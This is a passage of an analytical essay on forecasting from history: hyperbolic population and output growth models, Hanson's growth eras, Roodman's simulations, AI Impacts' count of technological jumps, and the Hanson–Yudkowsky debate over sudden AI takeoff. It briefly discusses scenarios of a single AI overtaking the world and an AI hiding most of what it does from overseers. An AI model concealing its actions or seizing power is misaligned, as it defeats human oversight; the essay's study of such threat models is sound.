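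Checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem earlier. The formula implies that population grew by an average of 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 2.4 per cent in the 1980s. Kremer's figures are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 per cent. The growth rate was already falling while the total still looked right, because population had started above the formula's curve. This may be why recent studies disagree about when hyperbolic growth ended. Yakovenko fits total population and puts the change around 2000. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) analyses growth rates instead and finds a different pattern over the last six decades.

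Cohen argues that the forecast failed because von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Little in the world totals up to the 1950s suggested that they would. The forecast also extrapolated much further than it seemed to. Von Foerster and his colleagues remarked that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That was true in calendar years, but in their formula population doubled about five times between the year 1 and that observation, and infinitely many times in the remaining 4 per cent.

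Von Foerster and his two colleagues predicted that population would approach infinity on the condition that it kept growing as it had before. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that they never expected doomsday and thought some form of social or biological control would prevent it. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but the formula still fails as an explanation because its claim that more people means faster growth turned out to be wrong.

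The formula may not have described the whole two thousand years either. It gives 95 million people for the year 1, whereas Kremer lists 170 million. Yakovenko finds that growth followed a slower curve until about 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and was hyperbolic only from 1700 to 2000. To avoid an infinite population, he adds a term that makes the total peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. Growth of even half a per cent a year from 2023 would take the population past that peak in about 2027, so the revised formula can soon be tested.

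### Kremer's mechanism

The economist Michael Kremer argued that growth should speed up as population rises. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so a world with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology about twice as fast. He combined this with Malthus's view that, for most of history, better technology led to larger populations rather than higher incomes per person.

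In the simplest version of the model, output $Y$ depends on technology $A$ and population $p$, with the amount of land fixed:

$$Y = A p^{\alpha}, \qquad y = \frac{Y}{p} = A p^{\alpha - 1}$$

Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so adding people to the same land lowers income per person, $y$. Population adjusts until income reaches the level $\bar{y}$ at which births just balance deaths:

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

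If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Kremer then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. With $g$ for research productivity per person and a dot for the change per year, this gives:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = g p \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\, p$$

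The last equation is almost the same as von Foerster's, but Kremer derived it from claims about invention and food supply, which economists can check separately.

He first compared growth rates with population levels over 37 periods since one million BC. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. He also considered a rival model in which technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect. To match the population record, technology would have to improve eight times as fast each time it doubled. It had roughly doubled since the Second World War without any such acceleration.

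### A test on islands and continents

Kremer's best evidence came from facts he had not used to fit the curve. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology during the thousands of years without contact, and by about 1500 they had.

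| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Kremer's calculated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World (Europe, Asia, Africa) | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | none given |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order as their initial populations. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerangs and bone tools of the Australian mainland. The population of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order. Including Flinders Island lowers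 the chance to 1 in 120.

He also tried to derive the densities themselves. In his model, a region with land area $T$ and starting density $d_0$ reaches density $d_t$ after $t$ years, where

$$\frac{1}{d_t} = \frac{1}{d_0} - \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\, T t$$

Kremer gave every region the same starting density, about 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose $g/(1-\alpha)$ to reproduce the Old World's density of 4.85. The model then gave roughly the right answer for Australia and Tasmania but less than a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. The value he needed for $g/(1-\alpha)$ was also about six times the one he had estimated from world population. Kremer suggested several reasons for the mismatch, including a larger starting population and limited contact across the Sahara. With ten million people in 10,000 BC and sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the model's figure for the Americas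 rises to about 0.2.

The ranking is good evidence against theories in which technology advances at the same pace everywhere, but weaker evidence against other explanations that favour large regions. Jared Diamond later argued that Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would also put the Old World first. The figure of one in 24 compares Kremer's theory with chance, not with Diamond's theory.

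Kremer's fuller model also explains the slowdown in population growth that von Foerster's formula failed to predict. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, incomes rise. Richer people tend to have fewer children, so population growth then falls. Kremer already knew about the slowdown, so he was partly fitting the model to a known fact, but economists had separate evidence that fertility declines at high incomes. Unlike von Foerster's formula, Kremer's model includes a condition under which population growth should stop accelerating.

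### Hanson's eras and Roodman's random histories

Kremer's account has growth accelerating continuously. Robin Hanson fitted a series of eras instead, each with its own steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He joined the exponential curves $x$ and $y$ of neighbouring eras with the formula

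$$C(x,y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

A large $a$ makes the change between eras abrupt, and a value near zero makes it gradual. Hanson's fit gave $a$ = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He interpreted this to mean that farming replaced hunting, because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

| Era | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
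|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 144 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson also compared early human economic growth with the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. If growth speeds up by one of these factors in the next era, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought this era could well begin within a century. In his later post *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts an economy that doubles every month or faster, and admits that the data on the earliest eras are poor.

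The narrow range of weeks is misleading because it depends on three ratios, one of which concerns brains. Another of Hanson's models, a sum of four exponential curves, gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era.

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also an inference. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but he thought the transition to industry was still under way. His formula implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years at the midpoint of that transition, in 2020. The actual figure is now about 25 years, so growth has slowed when his preferred model implied it would speed up.

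Hanson's own check against past data supported the same conclusion. He refitted both models to data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow over the following century. The simple sum predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37, while the preferred model predicted 22, even though it had fitted the full record slightly better.

David Roodman returned to continuous acceleration in 2020 but added chance. He described his model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In its simplest form, world output $Y$ grows at the rate

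$$\frac{\dot{Y}}{Y} = s Y^{B}$$

and random shocks push it up or down. Because the growth rate depends on output, a shock such as the Black Death also slows later growth. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If $B$ is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and without shocks output becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman estimated $B$ at about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. He then simulated 10,000 futures from 2019 onwards. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

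Roodman used the same method to find out where his model fails. He fitted it to data up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than on 95 per cent of them. Output was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, and it was low relative to the simulations in all four results since 1990. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly between high and low. Roodman concluded that the industrial revolution was too large and sudden for his model to treat as ordinary chance.

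The recent shortfall is easy to see in the growth rate. Roodman's smooth curve towards 2047 passes close to actual output in 2019, but it implies growth of about 6.4 per cent that year. World output had grown by an average of about 3.7 per cent a year since 2000. As with von Foerster's formula, the curve was still close to the actual level after its growth rate had diverged from the actual rate.

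Roodman takes the model's infinite output as a sign that something it leaves out will eventually matter, not as a forecast. New technologies take time to spread, for instance, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that models of this kind don't reach infinity when they advance in separate steps. In one of Roodman's simulations, the economy uses up its natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable, and that AI is the most plausible cause if it explodes again.

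### How much the early data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the data are too poor to support these models. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700 and got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the figures are compatible with steady exponential growth. Garfinkel thinks a single change around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as acceleration over thousands of years.

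The alternative estimates in Kremer's own appendix show how much is at stake. His main series has 7 million people alive in 4000 BC, and another has 86.5 million. For the year 1 the estimates range from 133 million to 300 million, which is enough to reverse the conclusion:

- In Kremer's main series, population grew from 170 million in the year 1 to 425 million in 1500. At that rate it would have grown about 450-fold in the preceding ten thousand years. In fact it grew 42-fold, from 4 million, so growth had sped up.
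- The demographer John Durand's estimates are 300 million for the year 1 and 510 million for 1500. At that rate population would have grown about 34-fold in the preceding ten thousand years. But an increase from 4 million to 300 million is 75-fold, so growth had slowed down.

Kremer found that growth rises with population in every series he tried. But those results depend heavily on recent centuries, when nobody doubts that growth accelerated.

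Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel under the post. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably useless for this purpose, but said that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence. Growth also accelerated between 1500 and the twentieth century, where the data are better, and three separate exponential curves fit that period badly even though they have more adjustable parameters than Roodman's model and so should fit better. Christiano added that people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously mainly because of historical folklore, which is no more reliable than the population figures Garfinkel rejects.

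Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration from 1500 onwards. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably raised population in that period, and he regards their arrival as something of a fluke. He also thinks growth had different causes in different eras, since foragers can't accumulate much capital and farming societies had almost no organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of changes makes a sudden jump less likely unless something caused them all to happen together. Garfinkel pointed to the historian Robert Allen's account, in which high wages and cheap coal made it profitable for English manufacturers to replace workers with machines, and each change encouraged the next.

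Roodman granted that growth may well come in episodes, but he thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. In Kremer's simple model, growth rises in exact proportion to population, so $B$ equals 1. Any value of $B$ above zero still leads to an explosion, though on a different schedule. A series of separate jumps can also lead to an explosion. If Hanson's next era doubles output every two weeks, the era after that could arrive within days.

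Garfinkel seems to be right that nobody can distinguish smooth acceleration from jumps using data from before 1500. Roodman is right that this leaves open whether growth will accelerate again. *A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky, likewise treats both continuous acceleration and a new kind of growth as possible explanations of the modern era. But the choice matters a great deal for predicting when growth might next accelerate. Roodman's model gives a median date, Hanson's gives a loose range, and a one-off industrial transition gives no reason to expect another acceleration.

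### Questions to ask of an explanation

The disputes over growth suggest five questions for any theory that claims to explain the historical record.

1. **How closely does it fit, and what would count as a bad fit?** Roodman points out that if a theorist places no limits on the errors, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline "fits" the history of population. Errors that stay on one side for decades are a warning, even if each is small.
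2. **What mechanism does it propose, and when would that mechanism stop working?** A mechanism also gives researchers something to look for in the present, as the economist William Nordhaus has done in tests for an approaching economic singularity.
3. **Does it account for facts that nobody used to build it?** These can be old facts, like the population densities of 1500.
4. **Would another credible set of data reverse the conclusion?** If so, a precise fit to one set means little.
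5. **Does a rival fit as well with the same freedom to adjust?** A model with more adjustable numbers can match accidents in the data, a problem that statisticians call overfitting.

Yudkowsky's account of the jump from apes to humans does better on some of these questions than on others. It has a clear mechanism, but it explains a single event and can't be tested again across isolated regions. Christiano's rival account also fits that event. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption does better on the third question, because they can check it against technologies they didn't have in mind when they proposed it.

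### The best of a bad lot

The fifth question covers only the rivals that somebody has thought of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem for inference to the best explanation in his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. Researchers can compare only the theories available to them, and all of those may be false, in which case the winner is just the best of a bad lot. To believe the winner, researchers also need a reason to think that the truth is probably among the candidates.

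Von Foerster's paper, for example, compared exponential growth, growth that levels off as a population fills its environment, and hyperbolic growth. The hyperbola fitted the world's population best, but it was a very poor guide to the next 66 years. A better explanation had existed since 1945, when the demographer Frank Notestein described how birth rates fall as societies modernise. The three engineers did not include his idea in their comparison.

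Peter Lipton, another philosopher, replied in 1993 that van Fraassen's position is unstable. Van Fraassen granted, for the sake of argument, that scientists can rank theories reliably. But scientists use background theories to rank new ones. A doctor who thinks an infection explains a fever better than a curse does, for example, is relying on existing medical knowledge about germs. If the ranking is reliable, most of the background theories must be roughly true. Scientists originally accepted those theories as the best explanations available, so at least some of the sets they chose from must have included a roughly true theory.

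Lipton's reply works well for medicine, where a large body of tested knowledge guides the ranking of explanations. It helps much less with long-run growth. Christiano and Garfinkel disagree about the ranking itself, including whether a simple equation deserves more initial trust than a complicated historical story, and they have no established theory of economic transitions to settle the disagreement.

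When comparing theories, one can leave room for theories that nobody has proposed. Suppose someone thinks smooth acceleration is three times as likely as separate jumps, but gives a 40 per cent chance that neither is true. Smooth acceleration then gets three-quarters of the remaining 60 per cent, or 45 per cent. It is still the best explanation available, but it is more likely to be false than true. Nobody can calculate how well an unknown theory would fit the data, so the 40 per cent is a judgement.

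Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* includes an argument, which it calls the ignorance perspective, for people who give this unknown category most of the weight. Someone who trusts no detailed account of why growth sped up, or of why it has been roughly steady since 1900, still knows that it has sped up a great deal over history, and so should give some probability to its happening again. Van Fraassen's objection has little force against this modest claim, because the claim doesn't require any of the proposed explanations to be true. But the claim doesn't specify when growth would accelerate or what would have to change for that to happen.

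## Choosing which past cases bear on the new one

Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed about how to interpret the historical record of population and output growth. Anyone forecasting the effects of AI must also decide whether that is the right record to use. Other candidates are the evolution of human intelligence, the spread of electric motors and the first flight across the Atlantic, and they lead to very different forecasts.

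Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a *reference class*. Estimating from a reference class is called taking the *outside view*, and reasoning from the workings of the particular case is called taking the *inside view*. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes students who would have predicted their finishing dates better by asking when they had finished last time and ignoring whatever seemed different about the new assignment. Yudkowsky doubts that this result, which comes from students who had past assignments to consult, supports using a reference class for every hard question.

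*The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recommends different methods for different problems. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they could predict each part of the flight precisely. Students estimating a new assignment should rely on their earlier ones. But when the underlying causes change, nobody can calculate the outcome, and people argue over which earlier cases are similar. For such problems, Yudkowsky recommends a *weak inside view*, which means picturing the process and drawing loose conclusions only where the arguments strongly favour one side.

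He illustrated the difference with the death of Socrates. Someone could predict that hemlock would kill Socrates because it had killed other people. A biochemist who had never heard of a hemlock poisoning could make the same prediction, but would need to know how the parts behave, in this case how coniine, a chemical in hemlock, disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

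Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over these methods in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single program, written directly by programmers, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 per cent.

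Hanson relied on concepts that economists had already used to understand many other innovations. His *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) uses a hammer to explain why. A hammer and a mask of similar colour and texture are alike for someone decorating a wall, but not for someone working out how heavy a tool bag will be. A comparison should therefore pick out the features that matter for its purpose. He thought the study of economic growth did this for AI because it deals with systems that grow by accumulating knowledge, so he treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as relevantly similar to the arrival of machine intelligence.

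Hanson also thought people should test new theories on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. For example, someone with a theory of how Einstein reached his great insights should first try it on ordinary insights, because there are many more of them to check. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts and that few other analysts had tried applying them.

Those concepts concerned *optimisation*, meaning any process that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection can produce a better amoeba without changing how natural selection works, and engineers can produce a better computer without changing their own brains. But an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the system that does the designing. Yudkowsky called this *recursive self-improvement*.

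He compared the difference to reinvesting the interest on a bond. With an interest rate $m$, and time $t$ in years, the two cases are

$$\text{interest paid out: } y = mt \qquad\qquad \text{interest reinvested: } \frac{dy}{dt} = my, \quad y = e^{mt}$$

A £100 bond at 5 per cent pays £250 in interest over 50 years. If the owner continuously reinvests the interest, the holding grows to about £1,218.

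Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out or to grow explosively, because he thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would be exactly strong enough to keep the process smooth. Suppose each improvement makes possible $k$ further improvements of the same size. If $k$ is below 1, one initial improvement leads to a total of $1/(1-k)$ improvements, which is two when $k$ is 0.5 and ten when $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ is above 1, the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it.

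This mechanism is real, but it doesn't show that smooth growth is unlikely. The world economy also reinvests its output in better tools and more research, and it has grown at a fairly steady rate for over a century. Yudkowsky answered that human brains stayed the same throughout. His argument therefore applies fully only once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

He did have a useful rule for deciding when to trust a trend. In 2008 he accepted extending Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, to 2015. He objected to extending it past the point where machines replace the engineers, because the engineers' speed of thought was one of the causes of the trend. He expected progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster took over the research, though he wouldn't say by how much.

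He also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth eras simply stopped. Hanson put the probability between a quarter and a half, and said it would be only one or two bits of surprise. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and two heads in a row carry two. Hanson was much less confident in his growth eras than in his view that no single machine would take over.

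### Hanson's test of the optimisation theory

In June 2008, before the main debate, Hanson tried to work out what Yudkowsky's theory implied about the past. If changes to the process of optimisation matter most, the greatest accelerations should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next greatest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the early fossil record and found that perhaps two of them fitted that second group. He thought the theory also explained farming poorly, because although writing appeared at roughly the same time, few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farming.

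Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed up growth if the past ones had no connection with earlier accelerations. In November, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had been measuring the wrong thing. If a new kind of wolf hunts better but needs more food, it may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves. A count of wolves would then show a decline even though evolution had produced a better hunter.

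Hanson's question was probably the best in the debate, and Yudkowsky had no good answer to it. The wolf example explains why past changes might leave no trace in growth, but it gives no reason to expect the next one to leave a large trace. Yudkowsky also said he needed much less historical support for a loose conclusion than for a numerical one. This is reasonable, but "a single machine will suddenly overtake the world" is a large conclusion even without a number. He also admitted that he struggled to think of a historical case in which the weak inside view and a simple trend had conflicted, so he couldn't show that his method usually does better.

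Yudkowsky's best reply applied Hanson's rule to the arrival of humans, asking which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted them. Hanson conceded that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to predict humans reasonably well. So his rule gives people a good reason to be modest about untested theories, but following it doesn't guarantee that their tested theories will cover everything that happens.

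Hanson's own comparison also rested on very few cases, since he knew of perhaps four transitions, the earliest being the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing list message, Yudkowsky had argued that a real outside view means looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. He distinguished this from choosing analogies that suit an argument, even when statistics accompany them. By that standard, Hanson's transitions don't provide an outside view either.

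### The argument from humans and chimpanzees

The arrival of humans is also Yudkowsky's main historical example of a sudden jump in ability. In 2008 he said it only "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold. By the time Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed it, he gave it much more weight. The argument has five steps:

1. **Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains.** Yudkowsky cited their 95 per cent shared DNA and the similar layout of the two brains, although the human one is about four times as large. The remaining differences must be fairly simple for the argument to work. He acknowledged in 2008 that there had been time for a good deal of complex adaptation.
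2. **Natural selection never favoured science or engineering.** Few people would dispute this.
3. **Humans can build nuclear plants, and chimpanzees can't do even a tenth as much.** For this to be evidence about brains, the gap must come mainly from the brains themselves. Part of it comes from culture, since no human could build a nuclear plant without knowledge that others had accumulated.
4. **A small change in the design of a mind can therefore add many abilities at once.** Yudkowsky argues that natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes.
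5. **AI developers could make a similar change before weaker systems have transformed the economy.** This requires AI research to reach the change suddenly, and it requires the weaker systems to have had little effect by then.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. He argues that traits being optimised change gradually, while other traits can change very fast. In human technology too, he says, features that engineers aren't trying to improve often jump. The usefulness of AI should therefore improve more steadily.

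Christiano's answer requires that evolution could have produced a somewhat more useful ape if selection had favoured usefulness. It also requires that developers can measure usefulness well enough to aim at it.

He added a point about probability, which can be written as a limit on the likelihood ratio. Let $s$ be the chance that his explanation is right if intelligence has no threshold, and suppose that his explanation would make the human jump certain. The jump then has a probability of at least $s$ without a threshold and at most 1 with one, so

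$$\frac{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{threshold})}{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{no threshold})} \le \frac{1}{s}$$

If $s$ is one half, the human case can at most double the odds of a threshold, so someone who began at 25 per cent should end no higher than 40 per cent. If $s$ is one tenth, the same person could reach 77 per cent. The dispute is therefore largely about how plausible Christiano's explanation seemed to begin with.

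Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had shown that AI development differs from evolution, but had not worked out what path it would follow instead. He thought evolution had found a place where a small change brings a huge gain in generality, and that such places exist whatever the search is aiming at. He also gave examples in which something with nearly all the right ingredients had far less than a tenth of the effect. For instance, he said nobody can point to a company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10 per cent of Amazon's value.

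He granted part of Christiano's point. He wrote that because developers aim at generality, the path should look at least somewhat different from evolution's. He described the language model GPT-3 as having a weirdly shallow kind of generality, wider than one would expect from a biological organism at a similar stage.

Human evolution is good evidence that large jumps in general ability are possible. It is much weaker evidence about how often a search process produces them, because it is a single event and natural selection was optimizing for something other than general ability. To judge Christiano's claim that the qualities engineers try to improve get better steadily, one would want many examples from technology.

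### Counting jumps in past technology

The research group AI Impacts collected such examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, measures each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it contained. In the group's illustration, a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800:

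$$\frac{800 - 600}{2} - 5 = 95 \text{ years}$$

The researchers called a jump *large* if it was worth at least 100 years and *substantial* if it was worth at least ten. They called it *robust* if they judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. In total, 63 events produced 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, produced a jump that was both large and robust.

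The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures don't show how common jumps are in technology generally. AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound.

The results by type of measurement are more useful for assessing Christiano's claim. The group separated merely desirable features, such as a ship's size, from measures close to the purpose of the whole effort, such as how well a treatment works against syphilis.

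| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A desirable feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product served its main purpose | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Christiano's account predicts this pattern. If large jumps were equally common in product features and in measures of main purpose, all 11 would be in product features only about 0.6 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence because several of the trends overlap. For example, the study counts the tallest structure and the tallest freestanding structure as separate trends, and the Eiffel Tower produced a jump in both.

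The individual cases also show how a jump can arise from steady progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the record for passenger liners. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for years. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine already flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. But aeroplanes couldn't set an Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were much faster than ships.

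Yudkowsky's theory includes thresholds of this sort. He expects an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does to behave very differently from one that can hide everything, because the first would still be caught. The flight example supports his general point that a steady improvement can have an abrupt effect. It also suggests that people can sometimes predict a threshold. Grace notes that someone watching rockets gain speed in the 1950s could have predicted that military delivery across the Atlantic would suddenly become much faster.

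The size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend line used to measure it. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the kind of hyperbolic trend that von Foerster fitted to population.

Whether a past technology counts as a sudden jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the energy they delivered for a given cost. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to the bomb therefore depends on which of these two trends AI resembles. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can make a historical jump disappear by choosing the measure and the period to suit their story, though such choices can also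 make one appear.

### How slowly electricity spread

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. The prediction draws on another part of history, the time it took earlier *general-purpose technologies*, those useful in almost every industry, to have their full effect.

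Electric power is the standard example. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work.

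The argument carries over to AI because people must still turn a method into products, learn to use them, and then reorganise their work, and each step takes time however good the method is. An office that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, meetings and approvals is like a factory that installed electric motors but kept the old drive shafts.

Critics dispute comparing AI to electricity and other past technologies. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, points out that people could still contribute brain power when machines replaced muscle power, but it is unclear what they would contribute if machines replaced brain power too. This is a strong objection to using electricity to predict what will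 happen to jobs. It is a weaker objection to using electricity to predict the speed of adoption, unless AI systems become able to reorganise workplaces themselves, which electric motors couldn't do.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. After a similar time, personal computers had reached about 20 per cent and the internet about 30. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. If both findings are right, AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, and a willing organisation can get a large effect from it within a few years.

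Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned such comparisons. A personal computer was expensive in the early 1980s, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free, and someone who asks it one question a week still counts as a user. Bick and his colleagues' own data partly support this objection. Workers used generative AI for only about 6 per cent of their working hours in August 2025, though that was up from about 4 per cent nine months earlier.

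The adoption figures are evidence against using electricity to predict how fast people *start* using AI, but they don't yet show how long employers will take to reorganise around it. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because its staff build the technology and can check much of its output automatically, so hospitals and courts would be a better test.

### Two philosophies of history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that which past cases people compare with AI depends more on their views of history than on what they know about computers. They divide the debate into *transformationalists*, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and *skeptics*, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics think such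 forecasts are worth little.

According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate must take a position on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a stretch of history can support a forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. They think science can't prove any of the answers.

People have long disagreed about whether technological progress will keep accelerating. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made a similar case from computer chips. He accepts that each technology levels off along an S-shaped curve, but thinks a steeper curve always follows. The forecaster Theodore Modis used similar data and concluded that progress as a whole will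 level off.

Modis's preference for S-curves also led him to a wrong forecast. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini give the current American figure as about 92 per cent and rising. A forecaster who assumes that growth follows an S-curve still has to estimate where it will level off.

Fisher and Severini are convincing about the influence of these background beliefs, but they go too far in treating the third question as one that evidence can't help answer. They describe it as a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that hold them back, and they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, progress stays steady if total research effort doubles every 13 years, or grows by about 5.5 per cent a year, and speeds up if effort grows faster. Economists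 can measure how fast productivity falls and how fast effort grows, and AI systems that do research would make effort grow faster.

They also say transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof because they must defend a position on all three questions. Skeptics who forecast slow growth have much of the same burden, because expecting the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty also means choosing a reference class.

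### A sound argument about the wrong process

A forecaster can identify a real mechanism and still be wrong about what will cause the change. For example, an engineer might correctly calculate how much rain would make a river overflow, but a burst water main could flood the town first.

In 2008, Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement the biggest and sharpest break with the past, though he listed other possible causes of a jump, including a sudden increase in computing power. Over the following years, however, most of the progress in AI came from *scaling*, in which human researchers trained larger neural networks on more data with more computing power, and not from networks redesigning themselves. By 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts such networks during training, had "provided an alternate avenue toward some cognitive domains".

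His argument about compounding improvements may still be correct, and it bears more directly on AI now that AI systems do part of the research. But it was a poor guide to the years in between, because it described what happens once a machine can improve itself, but not how far other methods would get before then. Anyone who applies a historical mechanism to a new case therefore has to ask whether it is already operating there, and whether another process could produce the same outcome sooner.

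### Using several reference classes

Since the choice of comparison often decides the answer, a forecaster should try several and report all the results. Starting with a narrow question helps. The spread of electricity is relevant to how quickly people adopt AI, while the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is relevant to how quickly AI's abilities grow. Someone could therefore expect a sudden jump in ability followed by slow adoption without contradicting themselves.

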